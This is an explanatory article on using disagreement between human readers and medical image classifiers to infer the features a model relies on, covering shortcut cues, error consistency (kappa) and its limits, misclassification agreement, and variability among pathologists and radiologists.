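# What disagreement between human readers and image classifiers shows about the features a model uses

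## How could mistakes reveal what an image classifier relies on?

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to a category, such as "cat" or "dog", or "cancer" or "no cancer". Some classifiers do the same work as trained specialists, such as looking for tumours in mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) or collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, so researchers can give both the same images and compare their answers case by case. The two may be about equally accurate but make mistakes on different images. Researchers have tried to use those differences as evidence of what the classifier relies on. This may be a feature a radiologist would recognise, an irrelevant detail that happened to accompany the disease in the training images, or a real sign of disease that people overlook.

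A classifier can rely on the wrong feature without its developers noticing. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin cancer classifier that performed as well as dermatologists and was approved as a medical device in Europe. It had learned to associate the markings surgeons make on the skin with melanoma, and its false alarm rate rose by 40% in an outside test.

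### How a classifier comes by its features

Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in an image as a grid of pixel values and outputs a score, such as 0.83 for "cancer". To train it, developers collect images already labeled with the right answer. The training program runs some of these images through the network, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the gap. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats the process with the next images, often going through the whole collection many times.

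A *feature* here is any property of an image that a reader or a model can use to reach its answer. A network learns its features through these repeated adjustments, without anyone writing a rule that a ragged edge is suspicious. Early layers usually come to respond to edges at particular angles, later layers to arrangements of edges, and still later layers to parts of familiar objects, without an engineer planning it. Because the procedure only shrinks the gap between score and label, the network can use any property that helps predict the label, whatever the reason the two occur together.

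*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a deliberately extreme case, with a training set of 1,152 chest X-rays, one per patient. In 576 of them, the patient has both a collapsed lung and a chest drain, the tube that lets the trapped air out. The other 576 show neither. A model could therefore classify every training image correctly by looking for either the collapsed lung or the tube. Which one it looks for matters a great deal to a hospital, because a patient with a drain is already being treated, and doctors would most like to catch the patient who has a collapsed lung but no drain yet.

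The drain is a *false cue* (also called a shortcut or spurious feature), which is a feature that goes with the label in the training data but not because of the condition itself. Ordinary medical datasets contain many milder examples. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists the hospital where a chest X-ray was taken, the maker of an MRI scanner, surgical markings on skin, and the small letters that tell left from right on an X-ray. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) examined more than 100 properties of patients, machines and scanning procedures in breast MRI, and found that the two dominant false cues were the strength of the scanner's magnet and the orientation of the image. *Beyond Classification* (2026) points out that models that use such cues can do very well on images like the ones they trained on without having learned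 the signs of disease at all.

A *human-interpretable feature* is one that a person can perceive and name, such as the margin (the outline) of a mass. Whether a person can recognise a feature is a separate question from whether it has anything to do with the disease. A chest drain is easy to see and name, but it is a false cue. Classifiers can also use false cues that nobody can see. *Localising Shortcut Learning* reports earlier work by the same group in which MRI classifiers for Alzheimer's disease exploited patients' sex and race even where the traces in the image were not visually interpretable.

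Here, saying that a model *attends to* the margin means that it relies on the margin, so a change to the margin would change the answer. The phrase doesn't refer to a neural network's attention layers or to where a person's eyes point. Makino and colleagues study reliance in this sense by removing some information from an image, measuring how far the prediction shifts, and inferring how much the information mattered.

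### Marking the answers

A *reader* is a person, usually a trained expert, who judges an image in a study. To say that a reader or a model made a mistake, researchers need a way to establish the correct answer, which in medicine is called the *reference standard*. *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), defines it as the best available method for establishing whether the patient has the condition, and reserves "gold standard" for a method free of error. For a breast mass, the reference standard would typically be a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a piece of the tissue.

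Not every study has an answer key that reliable. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review about inflammation at the tip of a tooth's root, criticizes the usual checklists because a study can satisfy every item while its answer key is just another reading of the same image. It mentions one such label that caught only 27% of the disease found by examining the tissue. With a key like that, a model's "error" may only be a departure from what people thought they saw, which makes it harder to learn from disagreements between people and models.

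Answers checked against a key can be wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is a positive answer for a patient without the condition, and a *false negative* is a negative answer for a patient who has it. *Sensitivity* is the proportion of patients with the condition who get a positive answer, and *specificity* is the proportion of patients without it who get a negative one. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that both vary with the kind of patients tested and the choice of reference standard.

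Both also depend on the *decision threshold*, the level of suspicion above which a reader or a model gives a positive answer. A mammogram that scores 0.4 counts as negative if the threshold is 0.5, but positive if it is 0.3. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers and raises more false alarms without changing the features used. Readers' thresholds are harder to measure because radiologists don't normally put a number on their suspicion.

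### An invented reader and an invented model

A hypothetical study uses 200 mammograms, each showing one mass. Biopsies found cancer in 100 of them and a harmless growth in the other 100. The human reader judges each mass only by its margin, calling it cancer if the margin is ragged and harmless if it is smooth. The model was trained on images from two hospitals, North and South, which print their names in the corner of every image. North is a cancer centre and South is a screening clinic, so most of North's training images showed cancer and most of South's did not. The model learned to ignore the mass and answer "cancer" when the corner reads North and "harmless" when it reads South.

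Both rules work fairly well on these 200 images. Of the cancers, 80 have a ragged margin and 80 come from North. Of the harmless masses, 80 have a smooth margin and 80 come from South. Suppose also that margin and hospital are unrelated among the cancers and among the harmless masses, so that the same proportion of cancers have a ragged margin at each hospital. The images then fall into eight groups.

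| Biopsy | Margin | Label in corner | Images | Reader | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Ragged | North | 64 | Right | Right |
| Cancer | Ragged | South | 16 | Right | Wrong |
| Cancer | Smooth | North | 16 | Wrong | Right |
| Cancer | Smooth | South | 4 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Harmless | Smooth | South | 64 | Right | Right |
| Harmless | Smooth | North | 16 | Right | Wrong |
| Harmless | Ragged | South | 16 | Wrong | Right |
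| Harmless | Ragged | North | 4 | Wrong | Wrong |

The reader misses the 20 smooth cancers and mistakes the 20 ragged but harmless masses for cancer. The model misses the 20 cancers from South and mistakes the 20 harmless masses from North for cancer. Both have a sensitivity, specificity and accuracy (the share of all answers that are right) of 80%, so a table of these results would show no difference between a radiologist and a model that reads the hospital's name.

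The difference appears when the answers are lined up image by image, which takes four cells.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader right** | 128 | 32 |
| **Reader wrong** | 32 | 8 |

*LAION-C* (2025), which presents a set of distorted images for testing classifiers, explains how to measure agreement from such a table. An image raises agreement if the reader and the model are both right or both wrong, and lowers it if only one is right. Here they agree on 136 images and disagree on 64, which are called the *discordant cases*. The mistakes in these cases are *complementary errors*, because the other party classified the same image correctly.

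A second model that had learned to judge the margin exactly as the reader does would also be 80% accurate. But its table would have 160 images in the cell where both reader and model are right, 40 where both are wrong, and none in the other two. The two models would have the same sensitivity, specificity and accuracy, despite very different counts in the four cells.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) argue in *Beyond accuracy* that two classifiers can reach similar accuracy by very different strategies, so accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish them. Some studies therefore score a model in two ways. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), in a test on silhouettes of objects, scores a model against both the true category and the answer that most of ten people gave, and the two scores differ.

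### From different mistakes to different features

The reasoning that leads from the four cells to the features has three steps.

1. A feature makes some images easy and others hard. For anyone who judges by the margin, a cancer with a smooth margin is hard, and it stays hard however carefully they look.

2. Parties that use the same features should therefore find the same images hard, and their mistakes should fall on the same images.

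3. So if the mistakes of two parties fall on different images, the two are probably using different features.

The idea of looking at single images this way is older than neural networks. In the 1960s the psychologist David Green, who studied how people detect a tone in noise, proposed "molecular psychophysics", the idea that a theory of hearing should predict a listener's response to each sound and not only the average over many. In *Binaural detection with narrowband and wideband reproducible noise maskers*, Evilsizer, Gilkey and colleagues (2002) add that exact prediction proved impractical because nobody knows enough about the random variation inside the listener, so experimenters began replaying a fixed set of sounds and averaging the responses to each.

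Consistent errors don't prove that two strategies are similar. Geirhos and colleagues call them a necessary condition but not a sufficient one, and give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list in different ways but always produce the same output. The same problem could arise with the mammograms. Suppose every ragged mass had come from North and every smooth one from South. The totals for margins and hospitals would not change, but the model that reads the corner would now agree with the reader on all 200 images, including the mistakes. Its table would be identical to that of the model that judges the margin, so even perfect agreement with a radiologist would be no evidence that a model had used the mass.

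A difference in strategy need not be a difference in features, because a strategy also includes how a person or model weighs features and where they set their threshold. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) explicitly draws conclusions about features by comparing people and models on distorted images. When a distortion reduces a model's accuracy more than people's, the paper infers that the model relies more on whatever the distortion disrupts. When the model holds up better than people do, it infers that the model uses features that people ignore or give less weight. This argument is stronger than one based only on different mistakes, because the experimenter knows what the distortion removed.

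Without such knowledge, a researcher cannot identify the feature from the four cells. The 32 images that only the model gets wrong all carry the "wrong" hospital's name for their diagnosis. A researcher who sorted them by hospital would see this, but one who had never recorded the hospital would be left puzzled by the errors. The 32 that only the reader gets wrong are more misleading, because the model appears to have seen something the radiologist missed. Makino and colleagues encountered this problem in practice with microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits in the breast. Their models used fine detail that radiologists did not, and the analysis could not determine whether that detail was spurious or a possible new sign of disease.

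The second step in the list is also a premise that needs testing. It holds in the invented study because the reader there applies one rule consistently. Real readers and models that use the same features can still make different mistakes because of fatigue, a stricter threshold or a faulty answer key. One test is to compare experts with each other, since they have had much the same training. If their mistakes do not fall on the same images more often than chance would predict, we can learn little from finding that a model's mistakes do not match theirs either.

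A reader and a model can be wrong on the same images by chance. In the first table above, both are wrong on 8 images although they have no feature in common. Two unrelated parties that are each wrong on a fifth of the images will both be wrong on about 4% of them, which is 8 in a set of 200. The 136 agreements are also exactly the number expected by chance for two parties with 80% accuracy. The usual measure, error consistency, therefore corrects for this chance agreement.

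## How is overlap between human and model errors measured?

Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency in 2020. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen published in 1960 for checking whether two people sort the same items into the same categories. Error consistency compares only whether each answer was right or wrong, not which category was chosen, so the calculation is the same however many possible answers a task has.

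The people and the model have to judge the same images, and both have to make some mistakes. The order of the images can differ, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling it for each person because people make more mistakes when they are tired. If everyone saw the same images last, fatigue would make their mistakes coincide for a reason unrelated to the images.

### From four cells to one number

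Suppose that a reader and a model each classify 80% of 1,000 images correctly, and that their results line up like this.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader right** | 680 | 120 |
| **Reader wrong** | 120 | 80 |

The *observed agreement* is the share of images on which the human and the model are both right or both wrong. In this case, it is (680 + 80) / 1,000, or 0.76.

The *expected agreement* is the share on which two unrelated parties with the same accuracies would agree. Say the reader is right with probability p₁ and the model with probability p₂. If neither result has any bearing on the other, both are right with probability p₁p₂ and both are wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so

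expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

With both accuracies at 0.8, this comes to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

The reader and the model therefore agree on 0.08 more of the images than chance would give them. Agreement cannot exceed 1, so the most they could have gained over chance is 0.32. Error consistency, usually written κ (kappa), is the actual gain divided by the largest possible gain:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25

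A kappa of 0 means that the human's and the model's mistakes coincide no more often than they would by chance. A kappa of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, and a negative kappa means that each tends to succeed where the other fails. In the invented mammogram study, the kappa with the human reader is 0 for the model that uses the hospital's name and 1 for the model that uses the margin.

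*More Accurate, Less Human* points out that two parties with 95% accuracy would agree on 90.5% of images by chance. The same paper shows that kappa is a rescaled covariance. Two parties with 80% accuracy and unrelated errors would both be right on 640 of the 1,000 images and both be wrong on 40. The table has 680 and 80, which is 40 more in each cell, and those 80 extra agreements are the numerator of kappa. With a panel of readers, the paper replaces the single reader's result on each image with the share of the panel that got it right. Kappa then measures whether the model fails on the images that people tend to find difficult. People and a model can find the same images difficult for reasons other than shared features, such as a picture too blurred for anyone to classify.

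Geirhos and colleagues concede that "error consistency" is a slightly odd name, since the measure also counts correct answers. They kept it because people and models are usually right, so most of the information about how each works comes from their few mistakes.

### The ceiling set by unequal accuracy

Kappa can reach 1 only if the reader and the model make the same number of mistakes. If the model in the example improves to 95% while the reader stays at 80%, then on 1,000 images the model makes 50 mistakes and the reader makes 200. Even if the reader also gets all 50 of the model's mistakes wrong, the reader alone gets another 150 wrong, so they can agree on at most 850 images. Geirhos and colleagues give the general rule that observed agreement cannot exceed 1 − |p₁ − p₂|, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies.

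Here the expected agreement is (0.95 × 0.80) + (0.05 × 0.20) = 0.77, so the highest possible kappa is (0.85 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77), or about 0.35. The same calculation gives these maximum kappas for other models when the reader's accuracy stays at 80%.

| Model's accuracy | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.74 |
| 80% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.62 |
| 95% | 0.35 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
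| 100% | 0 |

Observed agreement also has a minimum, |p₁ + p₂ − 1|, because two accurate parties must agree on many images. For two parties at 80%, the minimum is 0.60, so kappa cannot be lower than −0.25. Kappa can reach −1 only if both parties are right exactly half the time.

A kappa of 0.30 is therefore modest for two parties with equal accuracy, but close to the maximum for a pair with accuracies of 80% and 95%. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that kappa corrects for accuracy but still depends on it. Accuracy differed greatly in some of their comparisons. In their experiment with line drawings, one person classified 89% correctly, while ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, classified 14% correctly. By the rule above, kappa for that pair cannot exceed about 0.04, so a value near zero would be very weak evidence that the two found different drawings hard. *Quantifying task-relevant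 representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) argues that such gaps explain at least part of the low consistency that earlier work found between people and models.

### Kappa as a share of copied answers

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a more concrete meaning. They imagine that a model copies whether the reader was right or wrong on a random share of the images, and is right or wrong independently of the reader on the rest. If the reader and the model are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of images on which the model copies the reader.

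The worked example shows why. Suppose the model copies the reader on 250 of the 1,000 images, so both are right on 200 of these and wrong on 50. On the other 750, the reader is right on 600 and wrong on 150, and the model is right 80% of the time whether or not the reader is. That makes 480 images where both are right, 120 where only the reader is right, 120 where only the model is right, and 30 where both are wrong. Adding the copied images gives 680, 120, 120 and 80, the four cells of the table, which has a kappa of 0.25.

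The classifier's "copying" of the radiologist stands for whatever makes the two succeed and fail on the same images. A kappa of 0.25 on 1,000 images doesn't mean that they used the same feature on 250 of them, and it doesn't identify a particular set of 250 images.

When the accuracies differ, Klein and colleagues multiply the copied share by a correction factor:

κ = copied share × 2p₁(1 − p₁) / (1 − expected)

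where p₁ is the accuracy of the party whose results the other copies. For a model at 95% that copies a reader at 80%, the factor is 0.32 / 0.23, or 1.39. The ceiling of 0.35 then corresponds to a copied share of 25%. This makes sense, because copying 250 results from this reader brings in 50 mistakes, and 50 mistakes are all that a model with 95% accuracy makes.

The factor depends on whether the model copies the reader or the reader copies the model. In the second case, it falls to 0.41, and the same kappa of 0.35 corresponds to a copied share of 84%. Kappa is the same in both directions, so when the reader and the model differ in accuracy, a kappa value does not correspond to a single copied share.

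The factor is 1 if the party that supplies the answers is right half the time. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend choosing images that people classify correctly about half the time. Kappa would then equal the share of answers that each model copies from people, regardless of the model's own accuracy. Otherwise, a model may score as less like people only because it is more accurate than they are. The advice works for tasks with many categories, such as the 16 kinds of object in the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues. It is hard to follow in a study where readers choose between "cancer" and "no cancer", because being right on half of an evenly divided set is no better than chance.

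### When one party makes no mistakes

Kappa is always zero if exactly one party is perfect. Suppose the model classifies every image correctly and the reader 80% of them. They agree only when the reader is right, so observed agreement is 0.80. Expected agreement is (0.80 × 1) + (0.20 × 0), which is also 0.80. The numerator is therefore zero, as it would be for a reader of any accuracy. Kappa is also zero if exactly one party is always wrong. If both parties are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined.

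A kappa of zero can therefore occur either when the human and the model both made many mistakes, on unrelated images, or when one of them made no mistakes, which leaves nothing to compare. Only the first case is evidence that they have difficulty with different images. Kappa can't be interpreted without both accuracies, because they show which case applies.

### How many images a comparison needs

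Kappa is calculated from a sample of images, so its value varies from sample to sample. To account for this, Geirhos and colleagues simulated pairs of unrelated parties at many levels of accuracy and found the range of kappas that chance alone can produce. In some of their experiments, each person saw 160 images. With so few, two unrelated parties of equal accuracy will usually have a kappa between about −0.15 and 0.15.

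This establishes whether a kappa differs from zero, but not how precise it is. For that, Klein and colleagues use *bootstrapping*, a way of estimating how much a result would vary by resampling the data already in hand:

1. List every image with two marks, one for whether the reader was right and one for whether the model was.
2. Draw as many images from the list as it contains, returning each to the list after drawing it, so that some images come up twice and others not at all.
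3. Compute kappa for this new set.
4. Repeat the drawing thousands of times and keep the middle 95% of the kappas. This range is the *confidence interval*.

The reader's and the model's marks for each image have to stay paired throughout, because separating them would destroy the overlap. The interval for the worked example runs from roughly 0.18 to 0.32. With the same proportions, it would run from about 0.14 to 0.36 for 400 images and from about 0.09 to 0.41 for 200. The interval for 200 images is too wide to show whether the reader's and the model's errors overlap hardly at all or a good deal.

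Klein and colleagues found much the same when they simulated two equally accurate parties with a true kappa of 0.5, the value at which intervals are widest. At 400 images, the interval still spanned about 0.2. That is roughly as large as the gap between people and models in a well-known earlier comparison, and much larger than most gaps between models in published rankings.

They advise collecting at least 1,000 trials (one trial is one answer to one image) for each party and choosing images hard enough that accuracy is near 75% and not above 90%. Intervals widen as accuracy approaches 0 or 100%. Perception experiments also commonly aim for about 75%, because people get discouraged when they keep failing a task.

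The 90% limit is related to the fact that kappa is zero when either the reader or the model makes no mistakes. If a reader makes only three mistakes in 100 images, some bootstrap samples will contain none of them, and kappa in those samples will be zero regardless of the model's errors. These zeros pull the estimate below its true value, so a small study of excellent readers can make a model seem less similar to them than it is.

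Before recruiting anyone, researchers can also use the copying model to work out how many images they need. They choose two plausible accuracies and a kappa they want to detect, then generate artificial results for the first party. They copy the appropriate share of these to the second party and fill in the rest at random. Repeating this for different numbers of images shows how wide the interval is likely to be. This is worth doing when each trial takes several minutes of a radiologist's time.

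### Which wrong answer did each party give?

Error consistency does not measure which wrong labels the two parties chose. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two systems with nearly the same accuracy, one of which mistakes bears for cats and the other bears for books. If they fail on the same bears, their error consistency is perfect.

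*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) makes the same objection, using the example of two models that are always wrong but never choose the same wrong label. It gives their error consistency as 1, although the formula divides zero by zero in that case. The objection still holds, because two models that fail on the same 99 images out of 100 and never choose the same wrong label do have a kappa of 1. The paper proposes a measure that compares the chosen labels and also uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible answer. This measure is convenient for comparing models with each other, but human readers seldom supply such probabilities.

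Xu and colleagues' solution is *misclassification agreement*, which measures how often two parties choose the same wrong label when both are wrong. They keep only the images that both parties misclassified, tabulate the labels each party chose, and apply Cohen's formula to those labels.

In the worked example, both parties are wrong on 80 images. Suppose that all 80 show bears, and that the labels are as follows.

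| | Model: "cat" | Model: "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader: "cat"** | 30 | 10 |
| **Reader: "dog"** | 10 | 30 |

The human and the model chose the same wrong label for 60 of the 80 bears, a proportion of 0.75. Each labeled half the bears "cat" and half "dog", so they would have matched on half the bears by chance. Misclassification agreement is therefore (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5. If the model had labeled all 80 bears "book", misclassification agreement would be 0. Error consistency would be 0.25 in either case.

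A model's wrong label is a clue to the feature it used. If it labels a bear as a cat, it was probably responding to fur or body shape, but if it labels the bear as a book, it may have been responding to something in the background. If a human reader and a model repeatedly make the same substitution, it is more plausible that the same property of the image misled both.

Xu and colleagues compare this to an exam. Two students who keep choosing the same wrong option may share a misunderstanding, but the question may also be badly worded. Images can mislead people in a similar way. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* describes distortions that hide the true category and suggest a particular wrong one, a "false lead" that draws many people to the same mistake. A model that also makes that mistake shares some sensitivity with people, although it may not use the same features on a clear picture.

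The measure also requires many images that both the person and the model get wrong. If each were 95% accurate and their errors were independent, they would both misclassify only two or three in every 1,000 images, far too few to establish a pattern. Xu and colleagues found pairs that scored high on error consistency and low on misclassification agreement, and others that did the reverse. They caution against interpreting either measure on its own.

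### Comparing mistakes on different images

Xu and colleagues devised a third measure, class-level error distance, for cases where the reader and the model never saw the same images or where only a summary of their answers survives. It compares the kinds of mistake the two make, without matching mistakes image by image. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, a later paper with some of the same authors, calls this measure *class-level error divergence*.

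For each true category, the calculation compares how the reader's mistakes and the model's are divided among the wrong labels. Suppose a reader who misclassifies a bear always says "cat", while a model says "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time. The average of the two patterns is 75% "cat" and 25% "dog". The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is the mean of the two patterns' distances from this average. It is 0 for identical patterns, 1 for patterns with no label in common, and about 0.31 in this example. The class-level error divergence is the average of these values over all categories, with more weight given to categories with more mistakes.

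Xu and colleagues add 0.5 to each label's error count before converting the counts to percentages, so that a label that never appeared in a small sample of errors is not treated as impossible.

Class-level error divergence can compare mistakes made on different images, which error consistency cannot do. A researcher could compare a new model with readers from an old study whose images are lost, as long as the study reported how often readers mistook each category for each other one. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* uses it to compare people's mistakes under two kinds of distortion, where the images necessarily differ.

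This measure is weaker evidence about features, however. A reader and a model might both confuse bears with dogs, the reader when the bear faces away from the camera and the model when the bear stands on grass. Their divergence would be zero even if they never failed on the same picture. Bears and dogs resemble each other in many ways, and the measure doesn't show which resemblance caused the confusion.

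### Tasks with only two answers

Much of medical image reading involves only two labels, such as cancerous or harmless, so each case has only one possible wrong answer. If a human reader and a model are both wrong about the same patient, they must have given the same wrong answer.

Misclassification agreement and class-level error divergence are both useless in the invented mammogram study. The reader and the model that reads the hospital's name shared eight mistakes, four on cancers and four on harmless masses. Their misclassification agreement is 1, the highest possible value, although they used no feature in common. Class-level error divergence is zero for every pair, apart from the small adjustment for sample size, because all mistakes on cancers go to one label and all mistakes on harmless masses go to the other.

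A single kappa combines two kinds of mistake, false negatives and false positives. Suppose the 1,000 images in the worked example are mammograms, 500 with cancer and 500 without, and that the human and the model are both cautious about diagnosing cancer. Each catches 60% of the cancers and never raises a false alarm, and whether one misses a cancer is unrelated to whether the other does.

| | Both right | Only reader wrong | Only model wrong | Both wrong | Kappa |
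|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 180 | 120 | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| Harmless | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No value |
| All images | 680 | 120 | 120 | 80 | 0.25 |

The bottom row is the original table, where kappa is 0.25. But kappa is 0 among the cancers, and there are no mistakes to compare among the harmless masses. The overall kappa is above 0 only because the human and the model both make all their mistakes on cancers. It is therefore no evidence that the same cancers are hard for both, which is what a researcher interested in features would want to know.

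Counting false negatives and false positives together can also hide a similarity. Suppose the reader and the model judge masses by the same features and rank them identically by suspicion, but the model has a lower decision threshold. The reader misses 200 cancers and raises no false alarms, while the model catches every cancer and raises 200 false alarms. Both are 80% accurate, and they never fail on the same image. Kappa is −0.25, the lowest value possible at those accuracies, even though they use the same features. Separate counts would show that all the reader's mistakes are false negatives and all the model's are false positives, which suggests that their thresholds differ.

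The solution is to make separate tables for patients with and without the disease and compute kappa in each. The first shows whether the reader and the model miss the same cancers, and the second shows whether they mistake the same harmless masses for cancer. The ceiling on kappa then depends on their sensitivities in the first table and their specificities in the second, instead of their overall accuracies. If a reader catches 80% of cancers and a model catches 95%, their kappa among the cancers cannot exceed 0.35, even if their overall accuracies are equal.

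Splitting the images also leaves fewer in each table. A study of 200 mammograms with 100 cancers has only 100 images for studying missed cancers. With so few, a person and a model with equal sensitivity whose errors are unrelated can easily reach a kappa of 0.2 or −0.2 by chance. If only 1% of patients have cancer, 1,000 images contain about ten cancers. To find out whether people and a model miss the same cancers, researchers therefore have to deliberately collect far more cancer images than an ordinary run of patients would supply.

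## How much do expert readers disagree with one another?

Even a perfect copy of a human reader would probably not reach a kappa of 1, because people don't always give the same answer to the same image. Suppose a reader always classifies 600 of 1,000 images correctly and guesses on the other 400, getting half of them right, for an accuracy of 80%. If they reread the images months later and guess afresh, they will be right both times on about 700 images, wrong both times on 100, and right only once on 200. The kappa between the two readings is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

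A model that copied everything about this reader, including the guessing, would also get about 0.38. Compared with that, the kappa of 0.25 in the earlier worked example no longer looks very low. Researchers therefore need a *human-human baseline*, the agreement between people on the same images, before they can say that a model disagrees with a human reader unusually often.

### Two readers, or one reader twice

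*Inter-reader variability* is how much several readers differ in their judgements of the same images. *Within-reader variability* is how much one reader's judgements of the same image differ from one occasion to another.

Two readers can disagree just because each is inconsistent. Suppose a pathologist would call a borderline biopsy abnormal on 70% of occasions and normal on 30%. Two of that pathologist's own readings will match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Two pathologists with these same tendencies will also match only 58% of the time, even though they use the same features, weigh them the same way and apply the same threshold. Readers can also differ in lasting ways, such as in their training or their definition of a disease, and those differences would persist if everyone reread the images. Only the lasting differences could come from using different features.

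Joann Elmore, who led a 1994 study of how radiologists vary in reading mammograms, later measured disagreement among pathologists in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015). She and her colleagues gave 115 pathologists in eight US states 60 slides each from a set of 240 breast biopsies. Three specialists had already read all 240 slides independently and then met to settle their differences. Of the pathologists' 6,900 readings, 75.3% matched the specialists' final diagnosis.

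Agreement was nearly complete for invasive cancer and lower for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. It was lowest for atypia, an abnormal growth that is not cancer but raises the risk of it. Of the 27 pathologists who read one slide that the panel called atypia, 13 agreed, 9 called it harmless and 5 called it DCIS.

*Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, a study of a new way to image tissue, cites figures for within-reader variability from earlier research in which pathologists re-examined biopsies six months after first diagnosing them. The last column of this table gives the results.

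| Diagnosis | Panel members' first reading, against the final diagnosis | 115 pathologists, against the final diagnosis | Pathologists, against their own earlier reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no atypia | 91% | 87% | Not given |
| Atypia | 80% | 48% | 53% |
| DCIS | 97% | 84% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 97% | 96% | 92% |

The last column is only roughly comparable with the others because it comes from different biopsies and a different comparison. Still, pathologists agreed with their own earlier diagnoses of atypia hardly more often than the 115 pathologists agreed with the panel. Much of the disagreement about atypia may therefore come from borderline slides that the same person would classify differently on another day.

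The overall agreement rate of 75.3% probably understates agreement in ordinary practice. Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many cases of atypia and DCIS, and they provided one slide per patient, where a pathologist would normally see several and could order extra stains. Agreement with the panel was higher among pathologists with more experience, at 80% for those who read at least 20 breast cases a week and 72% for those who read fewer than five.

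Radiologists show similar variability. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) asked seven radiologists to look for fractures in 107 X-ray examinations of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disease that makes bones brittle. The radiologists read the images first without assistance and then, at least eight weeks later, with the output of a commercial AI tool. Their agreement, measured as the average Cohen's kappa across all pairs of radiologists, was 0.52 without the tool and 0.74 with it. A human-human baseline should therefore come from unaided readings, because readers who receive the same hints will agree more than they would by themselves.

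On average, each radiologist changed their verdict on 18 of the 107 examinations. About 12 of these changes brought the radiologist into agreement with the tool, so its advice may explain them. The other six or so went against the tool, so they roughly indicate how much a single reader's verdicts vary. Practice may also have contributed, since about four of the six were corrections.

### 501 readers in 71 countries

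*CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger collection of repeated readings, with 103,592 readings of 50,312 chest X-rays by 501 radiologists and radiology trainees in 71 countries. The participants explained their reasoning aloud while tracing the relevant areas of the image with a cursor. Sharma and colleagues report 2 to 36 readers per image, but most images had only two. Their analysis of agreement covers 47,297 readings of 22,712 images, or about 2.1 per image.

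Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two readers. It was 0.92 for a collapsed lung and 0.90 for fluid around the lung, but 0.30 for pneumonia and 0.23 for "pleural other", which covers various abnormalities of the lung's lining. They attribute the low values mainly to vague labels. One reader might write "pleural thickening" where another writes "pleural other", so two readers can see the same thing and still count as disagreeing.

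The high values may be inflated. Participants could open the radiologist's original report on the image after about two minutes, and the median reading took 5.3 minutes. Two people who consult the same report are likely to agree more often than two who work independently.

Sharma and colleagues also trained an existing vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, to predict disagreement from the image alone. For each X-ray, they calculated what share of the readers disagreed about each finding. They also calculated how often three other vision-language models (GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5) disagreed with people. They trained their model to predict both numbers.

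In principle, the two predictions could separate ambiguous images from those that only the AI gets wrong. High predicted disagreement between people would mark an image as ambiguous. If the model predicted that people would agree with each other but not with the AI, there would be reason to doubt the AI's answer.

The published results don't establish that the model can predict which images readers will disagree on. On 300 test images, it predicted an average human-human disagreement of 36.0%, and the actual figure was 31.8%. For disagreement between AI and people, it predicted 35.1%, and the actual figure was 32.3%. These averages are close, but a model that predicted 36% for every image would match the human-human average just as well. A proper test would check whether the model predicted more disagreement for images that split the readers than for images on which they agreed.

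For individual findings, the model did not predict disagreement between people well. It predicted the most disagreement (39.2%) for the label "no finding", on which people actually disagreed least (26.4%). It did better at predicting disagreement between AI and people, where "no finding" had the highest predicted rate (50.4%) and the highest actual rate (44.1%).

The actual human-human rates come from the 300 test images, while the actual AI-human rates come from 604 images in other collections, so comparing them can't show which images people agreed on but the AI read differently. Most images also had only two readers, which makes the measure of disagreement crude. If radiologists in general were evenly split on an image, its two readers would still have a 50% chance of agreeing, and the image would appear unambiguous.

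### How the reference standard changes the result

The same answer can be a mistake by one reference standard and correct by another. Four standards are common in medical imaging.

A biopsy doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the image. But doctors usually biopsy only patients they already suspect have cancer, so a cancer that nobody suspected may never be counted. The pathologist can also misread the biopsy. Elmore and colleagues had no evidence that their expert panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes any better than the 115 pathologists' diagnoses did.

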